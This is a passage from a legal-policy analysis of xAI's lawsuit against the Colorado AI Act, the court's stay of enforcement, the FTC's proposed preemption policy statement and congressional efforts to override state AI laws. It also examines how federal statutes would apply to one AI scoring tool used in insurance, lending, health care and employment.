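Both cases involved a message to an audience. The Colorado AI Act was mainly about decisions, such as a loan officer refusing Maria a loan after a model gives her a score of 580. The score conveys information, and the First Amendment protects some commercial information. But in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on race discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech. If NetChoice's argument applied to hiring and lending scores, companies could challenge ordinary discrimination law whenever they used software to make the decision.

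xAI's argument also has trouble with Grok itself. Someone who asks Grok about politics is not applying for a loan, so the duties on high-risk systems would not have governed the answer. The act even excluded chatbots of this kind if they operated under a policy against harmful content. The duty that most clearly reached everyday use of Grok was to disclose that it was an AI.

Grok could have become high-risk under the act if a lender used it to rank borrowers, and xAI might then have had to give that lender documentation. The seller of a general-purpose model can reasonably worry about uses it doesn't control. But xAI would have had to show a real risk that Weiser would enforce the act against it. A dispute about one lender's use of Grok is also much narrower than the claim that Colorado was changing the opinions expressed in Grok's answers.

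xAI had a better argument against the disclosure duties. The act required developers to publish how they managed discrimination risks and to report some problems to the attorney general. States can usually make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products, but people disagree about what makes an algorithm fair. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with another Musk company, X Corp., against a California law that made social media platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. That decision doesn't bind Colorado's federal courts, and a summary of training data is more factual than a definition of hate speech. Still, xAI would have been more likely to defeat some of these disclosure duties than the whole act.

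### Was the act too vague?

A law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, xAI said the act did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system," "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination." xAI also said that giving all enforcement to one office invited arbitrary decisions.

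The act defined the first two terms at length, but the definitions left hard cases. It did not define "historical discrimination", but used the term only in the diversity exception. The word "unlawful" was a more serious problem because companies had to work out which other laws it referred to. But courts tolerate a fair amount of uncertainty in civil business regulation, and "reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law. The attorney general could also have written rules to clarify the act. xAI might have won a dispute over an unclear case, but it was unlikely to get the whole act struck down this way.

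### Did Colorado regulate other states' commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer that this also limits state laws, even when Congress has passed nothing, and call the limit the dormant Commerce Clause. xAI, which has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, objected that the act regulated its work in other states whenever a system affected even one Colorado resident.

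*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes this claim hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, though nearly all the pork eaten there came from farms outside the state. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, rejecting the idea that large practical effects in other states make a state law almost automatically invalid. Bullock reads the case as generally requiring challengers to show purposeful discrimination against out-of-state businesses, and the Colorado AI Act applied the same duties to developers in Denver and Palo Alto.

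xAI could also invoke *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock doubts that judges would use that test to overrule a legislature's view of whether an AI law is worth its cost. He expected the laws named in Trump's order, which means Colorado's, to survive a challenge on these grounds.

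The argument is stronger for transactions outside Colorado. Suppose a Colorado resident applies for an apartment in Texas, and the landlord uses a tenant-scoring system. The act covered decisions about Colorado residents, so xAI could argue that Colorado had no authority to regulate a Texas lease. But the act covered only companies doing business in Colorado, and a court could protect the landlord without striking down the rules for a loan made in Denver.

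### The April 27 stay

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to pause the case, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Legislators were about to rewrite the act, and according to the motion quoted by the law firm Proskauer, Weiser did not intend to enforce it or any replacement until he had finished writing rules.

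Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado agreed to a stay on April 27. He wrote in the *Minute Order* (2026) that a stay would save the parties the cost of litigating, would not harm xAI and was in the public interest. He did not discuss whether any of the claims was likely to succeed, so the stay is not evidence that the act was unconstitutional.

The order also applies to any legislation passed in the same session "replacing or amending" the act, so it covers the ADMT Act. Within 28 days after the final adoption of rules, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order blocking enforcement while the case continues. The attorney general may not investigate or prosecute any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request.

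If Weiser's office adopted final rules on December 18, 2026, xAI would have until January 15 to file. If the court then denied the injunction on April 1, the attorney general could never take action against a lender for failing to explain a refusal in February, but could do so for a failure on April 16. The 60-day cure period could then delay the first case over a curable violation until mid-June, rather than the March date implied by the cure period alone.

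The ADMT Act's duties can still begin on January 1, because the order restricts only enforcement. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the pause as covering xAI alone, but the order contains no such limit. The order also has no fallback end date, so if xAI never asked for an injunction, the attorney general would probably have to ask the court to lift the stay.

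### What survives the repeal

When a state repeals a law, courts usually dismiss a request to block it as moot, unless the replacement harms the challenger in much the same way. The National Law Review says the ADMT Act makes many of xAI's claims moot. The Justice Department's two counts are the most vulnerable to dismissal on this ground, because Colorado has repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the diversity exception had no purpose without that duty. The ADMT Act leaves discrimination to older laws such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. The department might have to challenge one of those laws to continue an equal protection case.

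xAI's claim that Colorado would make it change Grok's output has also lost its main target. It can still object to disclosures, since the new law requires developers to document their systems and deployers to explain adverse outcomes. But that information goes mainly to customers and rejected applicants and is mostly factual, which makes it easier for Colorado to defend.

A vagueness claim would have to target new terms, such as the test of whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. Crenshaw has already asked Weiser's office to narrow a draft rule that presumes such influence. The repeal weakens the interstate commerce claim least, because the ADMT Act still applies to out-of-state companies, but *Ross* is as much of an obstacle as before.

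No judge has ruled on any of these claims. Weiser's rules were apparently still unfinished in early December 2026, so xAI's 28 days had not begun. When Jena Griswold becomes attorney general, she will automatically replace Weiser as the defendant, and the stay will bind her too. xAI will have to decide whether the narrower law is still worth challenging.

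## Can federal law displace one state AI rule across insurance, lending, health care and employment?

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement arguing that federal consumer protection law can override state AI laws like Colorado's. Trump had ordered the statement in Executive Order 14365. The constitutional claims against Colorado had not included preemption, so this was the administration's first real attempt to argue it.

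The FTC argues that users expect accurate output from AI systems because AI companies have told them, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems aim for it. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal therefore misleads users, which Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids as a deceptive business practice. Under this reasoning, a state law that compels a company to steer its system in this way conflicts with Section 5 and is preempted.

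Suppose a software company advertises its credit score as the best available prediction of repayment, then removes length of residence from the model without telling the lenders who buy the score. On the FTC's theory, the company has deceived those lenders, even if it made the change because it tried to comply with Colorado law.

### Do users expect accuracy, and does steering deceive them?

In their joint objections, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC cites no survey, consumer study or complaint data on what users expect. The FTC does cite a figure that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers any further, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), but that shows only that people rely on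 the answers, not what they believe about the goals behind a system's design. The groups add that companies make different promises. xAI markets Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion," while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure."

These criticisms apply better to chatbots than to scores. Many questions people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer, but a lender can compare a repayment score with who repaid. The lender probably does expect the software company to aim for accuracy, and a company that secretly made the score less accurate could be deceiving the lender.

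Removing a source of bias doesn't necessarily make a score worse, though. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the FTC's assumption that it does. For example, if the software company drops a factor that barely helped to predict repayment, the lender loses almost nothing.

Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised the previous FTC chair, explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the FTC's theory covers companies' claims about their models but not the models' answers. A company could therefore openly build a chatbot with a political slant. The FTC can act against a company that never promised neutrality only by treating the sale of an AI product as an implied promise. In an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the commission refused to treat pure silence as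 deception because that would expand the concept "virtually without limits."

The critics accept that Section 5 forbids deception and that a company can't excuse a federal violation by citing state law. But EPIC, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), denies that obeying a state AI law is deceptive. It thinks a company that ignores such a law is more likely to be violating Section 5.

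### Does disclosure remove the conflict?

The FTC concedes that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing its model's aims. But a notice "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026). The law firm also thinks it is unclear whether a company could simply announce that its outputs comply with discrimination law.

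Still, the software company in the example could meet that standard by telling lenders, in its advertising and documentation, that it leaves out length of residence to reduce unlawful disparities. It would then be obeying both laws. The Colorado AI Act encouraged this kind of openness by requiring developers to tell their customers how they had tested for discrimination.

Moriarty concludes that a company can obey both laws through disclosure, which rules out the simplest form of conflict. That leaves the FTC arguing that Colorado's law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. The one case it cites is *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), about a Michigan law that required interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court found that law preempted because Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over interstate gas rates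 and facilities. Congress has given the FTC no comparable control over AI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

Arnold & Porter suggests a better version of the argument, which is that state laws might make hidden steering more likely by pushing developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. That could be a problem for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. But the FTC could address it by suing companies that hide these changes, without needing to override the state law.

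Another problem for the FTC is that Colorado had already dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The FTC acknowledged the change in a footnote but wrote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns," PPC Land reported. The agency seems mainly worried that developers could be liable for discrimination by their customers.

That liability comes from older discrimination laws, and the ADMT Act only divides the fault. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If this is enough to create a conflict with Section 5, almost any state discrimination law would conflict too, since each one gives companies a reason to adjust their software.

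### What force does the statement have?

A policy statement, which explains how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it, can't preempt state law. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out an order that the Federal Communications Commission had based on its internet policy principles, writing that "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy." Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also have to decide for themselves what a statute like Section 5 means, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

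The skeptics include TechFreedom, a technology think tank that usually dislikes regulation. It argued in March that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law" (*Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026)).

The statement could still affect companies, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court. To avoid one, a cautious developer might do less to reduce disparities in its model.

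The FTC does not appear to have finalized the statement. The public comment period closed on July 31, and on November 29 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as proposed.

### What has Congress tried?

Congress, unlike the FTC, has the power to preempt state AI rules, but it has not passed a general law doing so. The broadest attempt was in a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. The bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems." It exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology. It would therefore have suspended the Colorado AI Act, and the ADMT Act after it, but left Colorado's ordinary discrimination law in place.

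The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium, which seventeen Republican governors had opposed. In November, Republican lawmakers tried to revive it (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), but an attempt to put it in the annual defense bill also failed.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework recommending a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework does not itself override any law. Trump's order had called for legislation to preempt state laws that conflict with his AI policy, and had used Colorado's act as its example. A bill written to match that request would very probably have covered the act.

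In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Most of Colorado's rules on lenders and employers concern the use of AI, so they would probably have remained in force. The documentation duties on developers would have been more likely to be preempted.

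The two representatives are also behind the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Broadband Breakfast treats as the leading bill. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Its savings clauses exempt from preemption generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing.

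Under that bill, a Colorado lender would still have to tell Maria why it refused her. The Colorado AI Act's requirement that developers report discrimination to the attorney general looks much more like "incident reporting," so the bill might have blocked it. The ADMT Act has no such requirement, but a court could treat the developer documentation it requires as a form of risk transparency. Colorado could reply that its law isn't "new" if it was enacted before Congress acted.

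On November 19 Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any law that protects people more. Colorado's law might then survive entirely, but someone would have to decide whether it protects people more than the federal law. If Congress required audits and Colorado required explanations, for example, it would not be obvious which law was more protective.

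Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That makes a broad moratorium unlikely, but Trump can veto a bill he thinks leaves the states too much power.

### One scoring tool, four users

Until Congress acts, the effect of federal law depends on who uses the AI. Suppose a software company sells a tool that uses payment history and length of residence to predict how reliable people are. An insurer uses it to price car insurance, a national bank to approve loans, a hospital to predict missed appointments, and an employer to screen job applicants. Suppose also that a state requires all four to test the tool for discrimination and explain adverse decisions, without the exemptions Colorado gave particular industries.

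Congress has deferred to the states most on insurance. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not displace a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance" unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms clearly has that purpose. A general AI law might not qualify because its purpose is much broader, so a testing duty is better protected from preemption in a state's insurance code than in a general AI law.

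McCarran-Ferguson also limits the FTC, whose statute applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate it. Colorado regulates insurers' use of algorithms in detail, which makes the FTC's theory especially weak here. And if Congress passed a general AI preemption law without mentioning insurance, insurers might still have to follow state insurance rules on AI. (Employers that pay their workers' health claims themselves are a major exception, since another federal law, ERISA, shields their plans from most state insurance regulation.)

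A national bank has a better chance of avoiding the state law. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court held that states may not "prevent or significantly interfere with" a national bank's exercise of its powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), it told courts to apply this test by comparing a state law closely with those in its earlier cases. A duty to explain refusals might survive preemption, but a rule that stopped the bank from using an accurate predictor of repayment would be more vulnerable.

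Enforcement would be harder too. Under *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law but can't inspect its records as a supervisor would. Colorado's attorney general therefore probably couldn't demand the bank's test results just to monitor it. Maria's online lender isn't a bank and has neither protection.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act preempts less state law. It bans credit discrimination and requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, but it leaves state credit discrimination laws in force unless they are inconsistent with it. Federal regulators can't declare a state law inconsistent if it gives applicants greater protection. A state law requiring a second explanation doesn't conflict with the Act, though it may be inconvenient for the bank.

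The Fair Credit Reporting Act may be a bigger threat. It expressly bars states from regulating certain subjects, including some duties of companies that reject people because of a credit report. If the payment history the tool uses comes from a credit bureau, the bank could argue that the act displaces the state's explanation rule. The insurer and the employer could make the same argument. Courts have disagreed about how broadly to read these prohibitions.

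The FTC can't enforce Section 5 against the bank, because Congress left that enforcement to bank regulators. The FTC could still pursue the company that sold the bank the tool.

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, overrides contrary state privacy rules but lets states protect patients' information more strictly. It barely addresses whether a prediction is fair. A hospital could usually tell a patient what data it used without violating HIPAA, since patients already have a right to see most of their records. The Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programs and expressly lets states add protections.

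Preemption would be more likely if the tool were a medical device. For devices that have gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, federal law displaces many state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" its own. A tool that predicts missed appointments probably isn't a medical device. The FTC's authority is also limited here, because Section 5 mainly covers for-profit businesses and most US hospitals are nonprofit or public.

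Title VII gives employers very little basis for arguing that federal law preempts a state AI rule. Congress preserved state employment discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. In *California Federal Savings v. Guerra* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require pregnancy leave that Title VII did not. A state can therefore require employers to test their screening tools, but it can't require them to add points to applicants' scores because of race.

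The FTC has authority over most private employers, but a law about deceiving consumers fits job applicants poorly because they aren't buying anything from the employer.

No single federal statute displaces the state's rule for all four users. The employer and the hospital would have to follow most of it, and the national bank has the best chance of avoiding part of it.

### Should Congress override laws that span sectors?

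This uneven result is an argument for a national rule. The software company sells one tool, but its customers could owe different explanations in different states and be exempt for different reasons. Retraining the tool to satisfy Colorado may change a borrower's score in Ohio. The company could maintain a separate Colorado version, but a small company would find that harder to afford than Google would. A good national standard would also protect people in states with no AI law.

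The Trump administration argues against a patchwork of state laws, and Governor Polis, a Democrat, has also supported preemption. Arnold & Porter expects that some companies would welcome a federal argument against state AI rules.

EPIC replies that the patchwork of state AI laws is smaller than it looks. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and about 1,400 in the first half of 2026, but more than 80% of them did not advance, and most covered a narrow use of AI. But if even 10% of the 2025 bills passed, companies would have about 120 new laws to check. EPIC adds that California has many AI laws and still has most of the country's AI companies. This is weak evidence that the laws are harmless, because most of those companies settled there before the laws existed.

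EPIC's better argument is that Congress has no substitute ready. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state rules without creating federal ones. Federal enforcement of existing law is also weakening. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, so a borrower in Maria's position might depend on the state to investigate. She can also vote for her state's attorney general, who answers to far fewer people than a federal agency does.

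In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups urged the FTC to withdraw its AI policy statement. EPIC defends state laws more generally as experiments that Congress can learn from. States also have expertise, especially in insurance. But that expertise is a better argument for Colorado's insurance law than for the Colorado AI Act, which made one attorney general's office responsible for eight fields.

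Obernolte and Trahan's June draft takes a middle position by preempting state rules on developing AI but not on using it. This makes sense for the scoring tool, because the company builds it once for the whole country, while the bank uses it to decide on a particular loan in Denver. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

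It can be hard to distinguish developing an AI tool from using one. If the bank retrains the tool on its own customers' data, it may become a developer too, and a broad reading of "developer" could exempt it from state rules meant for lenders. The bank also needs information from the software company to explain its decisions. If Congress stopped states from requiring the company to provide that information and didn't create a federal requirement, the bank might be unable to tell a rejected borrower why the tool gave her a low score.
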